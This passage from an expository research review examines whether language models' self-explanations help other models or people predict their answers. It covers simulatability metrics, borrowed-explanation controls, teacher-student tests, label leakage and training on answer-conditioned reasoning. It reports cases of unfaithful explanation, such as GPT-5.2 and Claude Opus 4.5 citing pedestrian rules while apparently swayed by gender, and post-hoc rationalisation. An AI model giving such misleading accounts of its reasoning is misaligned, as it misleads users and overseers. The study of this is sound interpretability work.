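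Five language models acted as simulators, which the researchers call predictors. The models they simulated got only about 39% to 67% of the profiles right on average, so a predictor could not do well just by finding the correct answer.

A predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

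If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30, which means they removed 30% of the errors. The same six-point gain from a starting accuracy of 60% would give an NSG of only 0.15. A score of 0 means that the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative score means that they lowered it.

The NSG was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The table shows eight of these models. The last column gives the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

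| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
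| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but among the larger ones size made no consistent difference. Even a perfect predictor could not score 1 on at least some models, because they did not always give the same answer when asked the same question again. The researchers estimated that it would score 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency explains less than half of the remaining errors.

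The score still depends on the predictor, even after dividing by the room for improvement. Averaged over the 18 models, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34. They raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a better predictor, from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23. The five predictors broadly agreed on which models had the most useful explanations, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the absolute scores.

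Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. If the models kept their answers on about 65% of the changed questions, this correction would account for Qwen 3 32B's entire gain. An accurate explanation should have this effect because it shows which features did not matter. But any persuasive argument for the original answer might also lead a predictor to choose that answer again. A rule that always predicts the original answer would be a useful baseline.

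### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors still had to guess the original model's next answer. The comparison covered the three strongest models in each family.

| Family being predicted | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations |
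|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

Models' own explanations helped predictors more than borrowed ones did in every family, by 0.017 to 0.043, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. However, borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors could come from a model with no information about the one being predicted.

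One case shows what the rest might be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education. In the changed profile, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

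A model's own explanations may be accurate even when borrowed explanations also predict its answers, because one explanation can accurately describe two models that weigh the same features in the same way. Better predictions from a model's own explanations do not rule out rationalisation either. If a model reaches an answer first and generates a justification afterwards, the justification will still reflect tendencies that influence its next answer. The explanation can then help predict that next answer without describing how the model reached the first.

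Mayne and colleagues describe the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model might inspect its own reasoning and report it, or might have learned facts about itself during training. They measure whether an explanation describes the reasoning, even if the explanation did not help cause the answer. They expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve, which would make explanations that cause the answer rarer.

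The control also differs from rationalisation because the borrowed explanation came from a model defending an answer it had reached itself. A closer test would give an outsider many examples of the first model's behaviour, along with its answer, and ask for the best justification. *Would this change your answer?* describes a related experiment that used predictions instead of explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of how changes to a prompt affected one of the two models, then tested both on new examples. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training.

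The two results are compatible, because a model may know something about itself that an outsider lacks at first but can learn from enough examples. The second paper presents its result cautiously, since Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test that used only hints.

### Whether the order made a difference

Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, but they report only the combined results, so the study does not show whether the order mattered. Comparing the two orders would be most informative for the Gemma models, the only ones that could not reason before their visible reply.

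Other comparisons disagree. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found almost no difference on StrategyQA between explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it. With a weaker language model as the predictor, they raised accuracy by 31.5 and 30.2 points respectively. With a stronger one, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. In the later study by the same researchers, Hong and Roth, reasoning written before the answer helped several times as much as explanations written after it.

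Mayne and colleagues got the opposite result with the Qwen models, where the explanations in the visible replies were more useful than the hidden reasoning. This may be because the explanations were much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722, and because the prompt had explicitly asked for the important factors. A text's usefulness seems to depend more on whether it contains the information the predictor needs than on whether it comes before the answer.

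For example, in a later study where both questions were about the same passage, Hong and Roth altered the passage to find the one or two sentences that had most influenced the model's answer. Giving the predictor those sentences raised exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 points, more than three times the gain from the explanations that the models wrote after answering.

### Where explanations mislead

In Mayne and colleagues' results, NSG varied widely between tasks, averaging 0.43 on the diabetes profiles but only 0.06 on the moral dilemmas. All four Gemma models scored below zero on the dilemmas, so predictors would have done better without these models' explanations.

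In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could drive into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that the car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

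The wider results do not show a general pattern of models hiding biases, although the model appears to be hiding one here. On the income profiles, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when it did not, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

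The term "highly misleading" is also a little strong, because it covers every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, including cases where they might have been wrong without it. Some cases will also be due to a model answering inconsistently. Even so, a rate of 6% to 9% for the larger models is too high for anyone who has to rely on a single explanation. The proprietary models' stated confidence is some guide to how much an explanation helps. Explanations of answers that Claude Opus 4.5 marked as high confidence raised accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 points for medium confidence.

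### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

The main evidence against a general benefit comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which studied surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of decisions about profiles. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function that generates random numbers. Gemma gave the wrong range for the numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match their roles. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

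A language model carried out thousands of such investigations, changing one part of a prompt at a time and sampling new responses. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between.

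They then asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims from the conversation, with and without the explanation. The explanations did not help the simulators for either model.

The choice of model doesn't easily explain why these results differ from Mayne and colleagues', because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations of the profiles raised accuracy by 8.1 points, an NSG of 0.29. Qwen3-8B ran without hidden reasoning in the study of conversations, but the Gemma models wrote useful explanations of the profiles without it. The difference in tasks accounts for the results better, for several reasons.

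A profile has 8 to 13 features, and the changed version differs in one or two of them. An explanation can easily mention most of the features and indicate which ones counted for or against the answer. A conversation can contain more than a thousand tokens, and the edit may affect any of them, so even a correct explanation may not mention the part that changes. The simulators in the conversation study also saw the model's whole response, which already gave them more information than a yes or no would.

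The conversation study also selected behaviour for being unexpected, which makes an obvious explanation more likely to be wrong. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, the model cited the programme's popularity. But the programme was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A simulator that accepted popularity as a plausible reason would have made the wrong prediction. The false claims were also difficult, because each described an edit that the investigating model had selected as worth trying.

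Neither set of tasks represents everything people ask of a language model. The profiles probably favour explanations, because conventional reasons are good predictors of who has heart disease or who will leave a job. Mayne and colleagues' lower scores outside the profiles are consistent with this. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the NSG was only 0.09 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B. The conversations probably put explanations at a disadvantage, because they involve surprising behaviour. But people most want surprising behaviour explained, so the lack of benefit there is a serious limitation.

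### People as simulators

Language models made the predictions in both of those studies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of StrategyQA questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they could read GPT-4's explanation. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

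The improvement in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. The increase in confidence is harder to attribute to chance. The explanations made people feel that they understood GPT-4 much better but hardly improved their predictions, which is a concern. In some cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

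The language-model judges appeared to benefit far more, by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, but these gains may not be comparable with the human results. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one type of yes/no question, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the judges could decline to predict. If so, part of their gain came from declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. A model's gain is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

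In this study, explanations mostly made the judges less likely to predict that the model would repeat its original answer. The drop was 20 to 30 points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and another model had written the changed question. This helps with one doubt about Mayne and colleagues' results, which was that explanations might simply make predictors expect the original answer again.

### Training models to explain themselves predictably

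Developers can reward models for writing explanations that help predict the models' other answers, as Hase and Potts did. Their training helped far more with hints than with general changes to the question. Hints are easier to handle because the trained model can learn to look for one particular kind of influence.

*Would this change your answer?* took a broader approach, training the two Qwen models on the results of the conversation investigations so that each would explain its behaviour and list the edits that did and did not change it. The trained explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Weak simulators had little else to go on, whereas strong ones could often have predicted the outcome from the conversation and were misled by explanations that were specific and confident but often wrong.

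The researchers also trained the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Training on this simpler task worked much better, and on new conversations both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text.

A test with Qwen3-8B shows how much the two skills can differ. Users asked whether someone was in the wrong in a dispute and added their own opinion, which sometimes changed the model's verdict. After the yes/no training, the model predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of the cases where it was not. After the explanation training, it attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of the cases where it had not, so it had learned to give a common type of explanation without learning when that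 explanation applied.

Training can also make its own examples out of date, because they describe how the model behaved before training and training may change that behaviour. The researchers added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses almost unchanged, but this did not improve the model's predictions.

Explanations may improve without any training aimed at them. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 that its developers had released from each stage of training. The NSG stayed level or fell while the model learned from large collections of text, then rose as the developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. This pattern comes from one family of models and may not hold for others.

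### Choosing the changed questions

The result of the test depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose. In the human study, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% across seven ways of changing the question, and the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. A researcher could probably choose questions to support either conclusion, that explanations work or that they don't.

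Chen and colleagues generated their questions from the explanation and kept only those that could be answered from it. This makes sense for checking what an explanation claims, but will often miss what it leaves out. Mayne and colleagues chose their changed profiles without looking at the explanation, so they could find omissions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. It gave her executive job as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced. Since race and marital status both changed, the pair does not show whether one or both affected the prediction.

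Changed questions should also be realistic. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, and it produced a company executive on a very low salary and a patient in her thirties whose menopause had begun at 40 or later. A model's response to an impossible patient shows little about how it treats real ones. Choosing existing profiles avoids this problem, but works only where a suitable dataset exists.

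How much the two questions differ also affects the result. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell as the profiles differed in more features. Repeating the original answer will usually be correct if the questions are too similar, but if they are too different, the simulator needs information that the explanation could not reasonably include.

In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation makes clear that the model compares weights, but to predict the answer, the simulator also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

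Chen and colleagues told their annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because checking how the model would fill them for every question would take too long. This can penalise a truthful explanation. Suppose a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. It will answer that pigs cannot use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation, but the annotators will have predicted that it would say they can.

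The opposite error is also possible, because an explanation can contain the answer to the changed question. In the passage experiments, one question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's earlier reasoning had noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor inferred that the model would probably find no answer and changed its prediction. Counterfactual tests remove the benefit of restating the original answer, but an explanation can still leak facts that help answer the next question. Explanations borrowed from another model, as in Hong and Roth's experiment, are a useful check because leaked facts will help the predictor whichever model they come from.

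A single answer to each question also can't test an explanation that admits uncertainty. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, its answers should vary when someone asks again, and the explanation has not misled a predictor that guesses wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and comparing how often the model gives each one with how often the predictor expects it.

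## Withholding explanations at test time

In a counterfactual test, the simulator still has an explanation when it makes its prediction, so facts in the explanation can leak into that prediction. A stricter test shows the simulator explanations only while it is learning how a model behaves. The simulator then predicts the model's answers to new questions without explanations, so the earlier explanations can help only if it learned something from them that applies to the new questions.

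### The teacher and the student

Pruthi and colleagues proposed this test in 2020. They call the model that gives the explanations the teacher and the simulator the student. They compare the student to a graduate school applicant who tries to predict the admissions committee's decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. The committee's reasons for each decision would help the applicant, unless they were remarks such as "We received far too many applications".

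The student learns from one of two sets of examples, where *ŷ* is always the teacher's answer:

without explanations: (*x*₁, *ŷ*₁), …, (*xₙ*, *ŷₙ*)

with explanations: (*x*₁, *e*₁, *ŷ*₁), …, (*xₙ*, *eₙ*, *ŷₙ*)

After training, both versions of the student see only new inputs, and the score is

benefit = agreement with the teacher after training with explanations − agreement after training without them

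As with ordinary simulatability, the gold label plays no part, so the student gets credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose the training examples include the frisbee question and the teacher's answer, "air". The restatement "A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air" only combines the question and answer, which the student already has, so it adds nothing that could help with another question. The reason, that a frisbee counts as in play from the throw until the catch, might help the student predict the teacher's answer about a frisbee that has just landed.

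If the "explanation" consisted of all the teacher's internal weights, the student could copy the teacher perfectly without the explanation helping a person understand the teacher. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only formats that people can read, and include students built differently from the teacher.

Some later studies train a simulator on explanations but also provide them at test time, so the explanations can again leak the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this with a simulator of the same design as the original model. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, give a student translator a map of which source words mattered for each word of the translation. In one experiment, they calculate the maps from the correct translation, which the student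 must then produce. They use the student's scores only to compare kinds of map, but one kind could still score better just by revealing more of the translation.

### Early results with highlighted words

Pruthi and colleagues used highlighted words as explanations in their experiments and trained students on them in two ways. One trained the student's attention, the weight it gives to each word, to match the highlights. The other trained the student to predict the highlights as a second task.

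Matching a BERT student's attention to human highlights raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% when it learned from 600 film reviews. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank to 2.9 points.

The main experiments used another BERT model as the teacher and compared seven automatic methods for highlighting 10% of the words in a review. For comparison, the researchers highlighted random words and devised a code that marked the first 10% of the words if the teacher answered "positive" and the next 10% if it answered "negative". A simulator given this code at test time could get every answer right. The table shows how often a BERT student agreed with the teacher after its attention was trained on different highlights.

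| Highlighted words | 1,000 training reviews | 2,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME, which tests altered versions of the review | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Words with the most teacher attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The code made the student worse, probably because it taught the student to concentrate on the opening of each review. But it helped an LSTM student without attention that learned from 4,000 reviews by predicting the highlights, raising its agreement from 71.1% to 77.4%. Random highlights raised agreement to 75.8%, so most of this gain probably came from having a second task to learn. With 8,000 reviews, the code raised agreement by less than 1 point.

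The ranking of the methods also depended somewhat on the student and how it learned. The average rank correlation between set-ups was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The teacher's attention ranked first or close to first with every student, including the LSTM that had no attention mechanism.

Pruthi and colleagues then ran the test with 30 crowd workers, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the teacher's answers to 20 more reviews without highlights. The workers were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after seeing the attention highlights and 75% after seeing random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to learn a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, so an explanation that helps a student network may not help a person.

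### Putting the lessons in a prompt

Current language models can learn from examples in a prompt, so the student no longer needs training. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 ten questions with a smaller model's answers and explanations, then asked it to predict how likely the smaller model was to say "yes" to a new question. They chose questions with no correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, because an explanation that teaches calculus could help GPT-4 predict answers to calculus questions without revealing anything about the smaller model.

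None of the four kinds of explanation, including the model's own free-text reasons, reliably improved the predictions. To check that GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues had it predict the outputs of an artificial model whose rule they knew. Its average error (the distance between predicted and actual probabilities) was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of the rule, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore learn from an informative explanation, at least in this artificial case.

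In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a similar test on text classifiers, with explanations made of concepts. A concept here is a pattern in the classifier's activations, described by the words that trigger it most strongly. For a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, the most important concepts for the class "surgeon" included one described by the words "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery", "surgeons" and "surgical".

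The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the important concepts for each class. It then usually studies 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, which may come with the concepts behind each prediction. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

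With real class names, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with and without explanations. The researchers suggest it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. When the class names were replaced with placeholders, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", the explanations clearly helped.

### Simulators that do the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the ConSim experiments with newer simulators and added two types of explanation, highlighted words and free text. As mentioned earlier, simulators in these experiments scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and the real class names, although the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Many of the classifier's errors that they predicted were probably natural ones, such as mistaking a surgeon for a physician.

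The film review results show most clearly that the simulators were doing the task themselves. Given only the task description, all four simulators gave the gold label for more than 90% of the reviews. They agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever the prompt contained.

Concepts generally raised the scores of three simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the quality of the concepts hardly seemed to matter. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only words that counted against the class, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

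Free-text explanations did not reliably help any of these simulators. This is weak evidence about self-explanations, however, because the explanations were at best a separate language model's justifications of the classifier's predictions.

Explanations helped most on the hardest task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that a simulator relies on its own judgement when the task is easy and benefits more from explanations when it is hard.

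### What "Class_0" gives away

Anonymous class names prevent a student from answering "surgeon" just by reading a biography. But they also undermine the reason for withholding explanations at test time. Restating a label is useless to a student who already knows it, but if the student has seen only "Class_0", an explanation can reveal what that label means.

Poché and colleagues' baseline only names the predicted class. A simulator might have to sort biographies into Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, which stand for surgeon, dentist and physician.

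Without explanations, the simulator studies a biography of a man who repairs heart valves and one of a woman who runs a general clinic, both labelled Class_0. The second label is the classifier's mistake, but the simulator has no way to detect this. About half of the examples contain mistakes like this, so it is hard to work out what Class_0 means.

The baseline adds the concept "surgeon" to Class_0. The next biography, which has no explanation, describes someone who replaces hips. The simulator classifies this person as a surgeon and answers "Class_0", which is correct if the classifier also labelled the person a surgeon. But the simulator still has no information about why the classifier labelled the woman at the clinic a surgeon.

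The table shows how much this baseline improved Qwen-3.5-9B's average score, compared with no explanation and with the best real concept method.

| Class names in the prompt | Gain over no explanation | Gain over the best concept method |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0.138 | 0.022 |
| Real | No significant difference | None: the baseline ranked lower |

Since the baseline helped only when the names were anonymous, its advantage came from decoding them.

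Real concept methods probably benefit in the same way. A concept described by "surgeon", "surgery" and "surgical" identifies Class_0 almost as well as the class name does. Judging by the table, the best concept method improved the score by about 0.116 when the class names were anonymous, but by at most about 0.02 when they were real. Most of the apparent benefit in the anonymous version may therefore come from decoding the labels.

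### When students and judges disagree

Hong and Roth compared a trained student with GPT-5-mini, the judge in their counterfactual test. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger model's answers to questions about passages. One copy also learned to imitate the larger model's explanations. Both copies then answered new questions about the passages without seeing any explanations.

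The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly matching answers, for the judge and for the student.

| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Student, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

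The tests' results differ most for the influential sentences, which helped the judge a great deal but did not help the student. Hong and Roth's explanation is that the judge can use a sentence immediately, whereas the student has to learn something from it that applies to other questions.

A simpler reason may be that the judge did not see the passage. Hong and Roth's formal description gives the judge the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions and the first answer. Without the passage, a sentence from it could supply facts the judge needed for the second question. The student always had the passage, so it would gain nothing from having a sentence repeated. Even randomly chosen sentences raised the judge's score for Llama by about 4.5 points, which is consistent with the judge not having the passage.

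For Mistral, the tests also gave conflicting results on the order of writing. The judge gained over six times as much from reasoning written before the answer as from reasons written afterwards, but the student gained slightly more from reasons written afterwards. For Llama, both gained more from reasoning written first. Training on step-by-step reasoning can also make a small model better at answering questions, so the student's gain of 15.3 points doesn't show that it learned how Llama in particular behaves.

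### Safeguards

The leakage baseline that Poché and colleagues recommend is needed whenever class names are anonymous, because the score of a method that can't beat it may come entirely from decoding the names. Beating the baseline by a small margin doesn't prove that an explanation is good either, since the method may reveal the names and add little else.

Their advice to use more cases in which the model is wrong works only partly, because simulators can make the same errors as the model. A comparison without explanations is still necessary. Harder or less familiar tasks also help. Mills and colleagues use questions without correct answers, which help more because the simulator has nothing to solve.

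Their other main safeguard is to use several simulators and report each one's results separately, since Llama-3.1-8B went against the pattern of the other three. The effect of the trained explanations in *Would this change your answer?* also depended on the simulator. Poché and colleagues' simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it might also do the task better without them.

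## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers also train student models on written reasoning to make them better at solving problems. Questions with correct answers are plentiful, but few come with worked steps. Developers commonly have a model attempt each question and keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. This produces nothing for questions the model always gets wrong, so they often show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The student then learns from reasoning that a model wrote to fit a known answer.

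### STaR and the second attempt

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, called this step "rationalization" and credited Rajani and colleagues with inspiring it. Their model, GPT-J, first attempted every training question. When it got one wrong, it tried again with the word "CORRECT" beside the right choice. If its reasoning then ended in that choice, the researchers added the reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had needed no help. They then retrained the original GPT-J on all the reasoning they had collected, and repeated the process.

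On CommonsenseQA, the method reached 72.5% accuracy with the second attempts and 68.8% without them, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the second attempts raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but they supplied reasoning for 0.5% of the training questions.

Checking the final answer is a weak test here, because a model that can see the answer can pass by copying it. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted examples in the training data, and GPT-J learned that the hint was always right. Asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the hinted choice. The check also misses vacuous explanations. One of GPT-J's arguments for the answer "increased knowledge" was only that learning about science would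 increase knowledge.

### Reasoning with and without the answer

A generator that sees the answer draws its reasoning from P(*R* | *Q*, *A*), where *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer and *R* is the reasoning, but the student will have to reason from P(*R* | *Q*). In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a train-inference mismatch and argue that students learn a confident, direct style that fails when they aren't given the answer.

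Conditioning on the answer need not cause this problem. By Bayes' rule,

P(*R* | *Q*, *A*) = P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*) / P(*A* | *Q*)

A generator that followed this rule would write its ordinary reasoning, but would more often write the versions that lead to *A*. Sampling many attempts made without the answer and keeping the correct ones has the same effect. But a model with the answer in its prompt doesn't necessarily follow the rule, and can instead write text that states the answer early or skips the search for a method.

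### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues use "reverse chain-of-thought generation" to mean writing reasoning from a question and its answer, and "anchoring" to mean the answer's influence on that reasoning. They sampled 10,000 user requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired them with replies that Qwen3-Max had written and refined. The answer *A* is therefore a whole reply rather than a short label. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the reasoning.

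Lexical anchoring measures how much of the reply's distinctive vocabulary appears in the reasoning. It ignores function words and words that are already in the question:

lexical = Σ idf(*w*) × min(count of *w* in *R*, count of *w* in *A*) / Σ idf(*w*) × count of *w* in *A*

The sums run over the remaining words *w* of the reply, and idf(*w*) is larger for rarer words.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the reply reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) of the reasoning. The uncertainty is the entropy *H*, which is 0 when the model is sure what comes next:

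trajectory = average of [*H*(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far)]

To save computation, the researchers averaged over five points in each text instead of every token.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished reasoning helps a model predict the reply. If *ℓ* is the reply's average log-probability per token,

probabilistic = [*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − *ℓ*(*A* | *Q*)] / −*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*)

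with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If the average is −2 without the reasoning and −1.5 with it, the score is 0.25.

Peng and colleagues calibrated the last two measures with four kinds of control text.

| Control text | Intended trajectory score | Intended probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written from the question alone | Low | Low |
| The same kind of reasoning, then padding and a jumble of terms from the reply | Low | High |
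| The reply with most content words replaced by placeholders | High | Low |
| The reply itself | High | High |

They then rescaled the scores so that reasoning written from the question alone gets 0 and the median of the four methods compared gets 50. They call texts that score below 50 on both measures "authentic reasoning". This label is too strong, because the cut-off depends on which methods they compared. The controls also separated the measures imperfectly. When they repeated the calibration with Qwen3-8B, the text with the jumble of terms scored 70 on trajectory anchoring, where it should have scored low.

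### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning. One prompt said three times that the explanation must not state or hint at the solution. A harsher version added that the "Almighty Ruler" would severely punish any leak. The table gives the rescaled scores for these prompts and for the outline method that Peng and colleagues propose instead.

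| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Do not reveal it, with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibitions slightly reduced the overlap in vocabulary, but trajectory anchoring rose by about 5 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model rationalises more under the prohibitions, though more subtly.

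The evidence that prohibitions fail to remove the answer's influence is stronger than the evidence that they increase it. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only about 1 point. Two other suppression variants scored slightly below the unrestricted prompt. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and the increase was no longer robust after the researchers recalibrated that measure. They had good reasons to replace it, because it was sensitive to length and did not compare predictions with and without the answer. Still, the increase depends so much on the measure, the model and the prompt that it needs replication.

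### The comparison with human thought suppression

Peng and colleagues explain the increase with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep tracking it. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and leave tests of its predictions to future work. One prediction is that the prohibitions make the model attend more to the answer while it writes.

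A simpler explanation is the way the score works. Suppose the reasoning about the frisbee already says that the disc is in the air. Showing a model the answer "air" then barely helps it predict the next words, because the answer is already in the text. If the reasoning avoids the word, a model without the answer stays uncertain for longer, and the gap between predictions made with and without the answer stays wide. Keeping the answer out of the reasoning can therefore raise trajectory anchoring even if the answer influenced the writing no more than before. The two further suppression variants fit this account, since their reasoning gave away more about the reply than unrestricted reasoning did and had lower trajectory scores.

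A text written to avoid a word still depends on that word, even if the writer never struggles to suppress a thought. Someone who must describe where the frisbee is without writing "air" will choose other words because that one is forbidden. The analogy with Wegner's experiments is also loose because his subjects were trying to keep a thought out of their minds, whereas the model has the reply in its prompt throughout.

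### Writing an outline first

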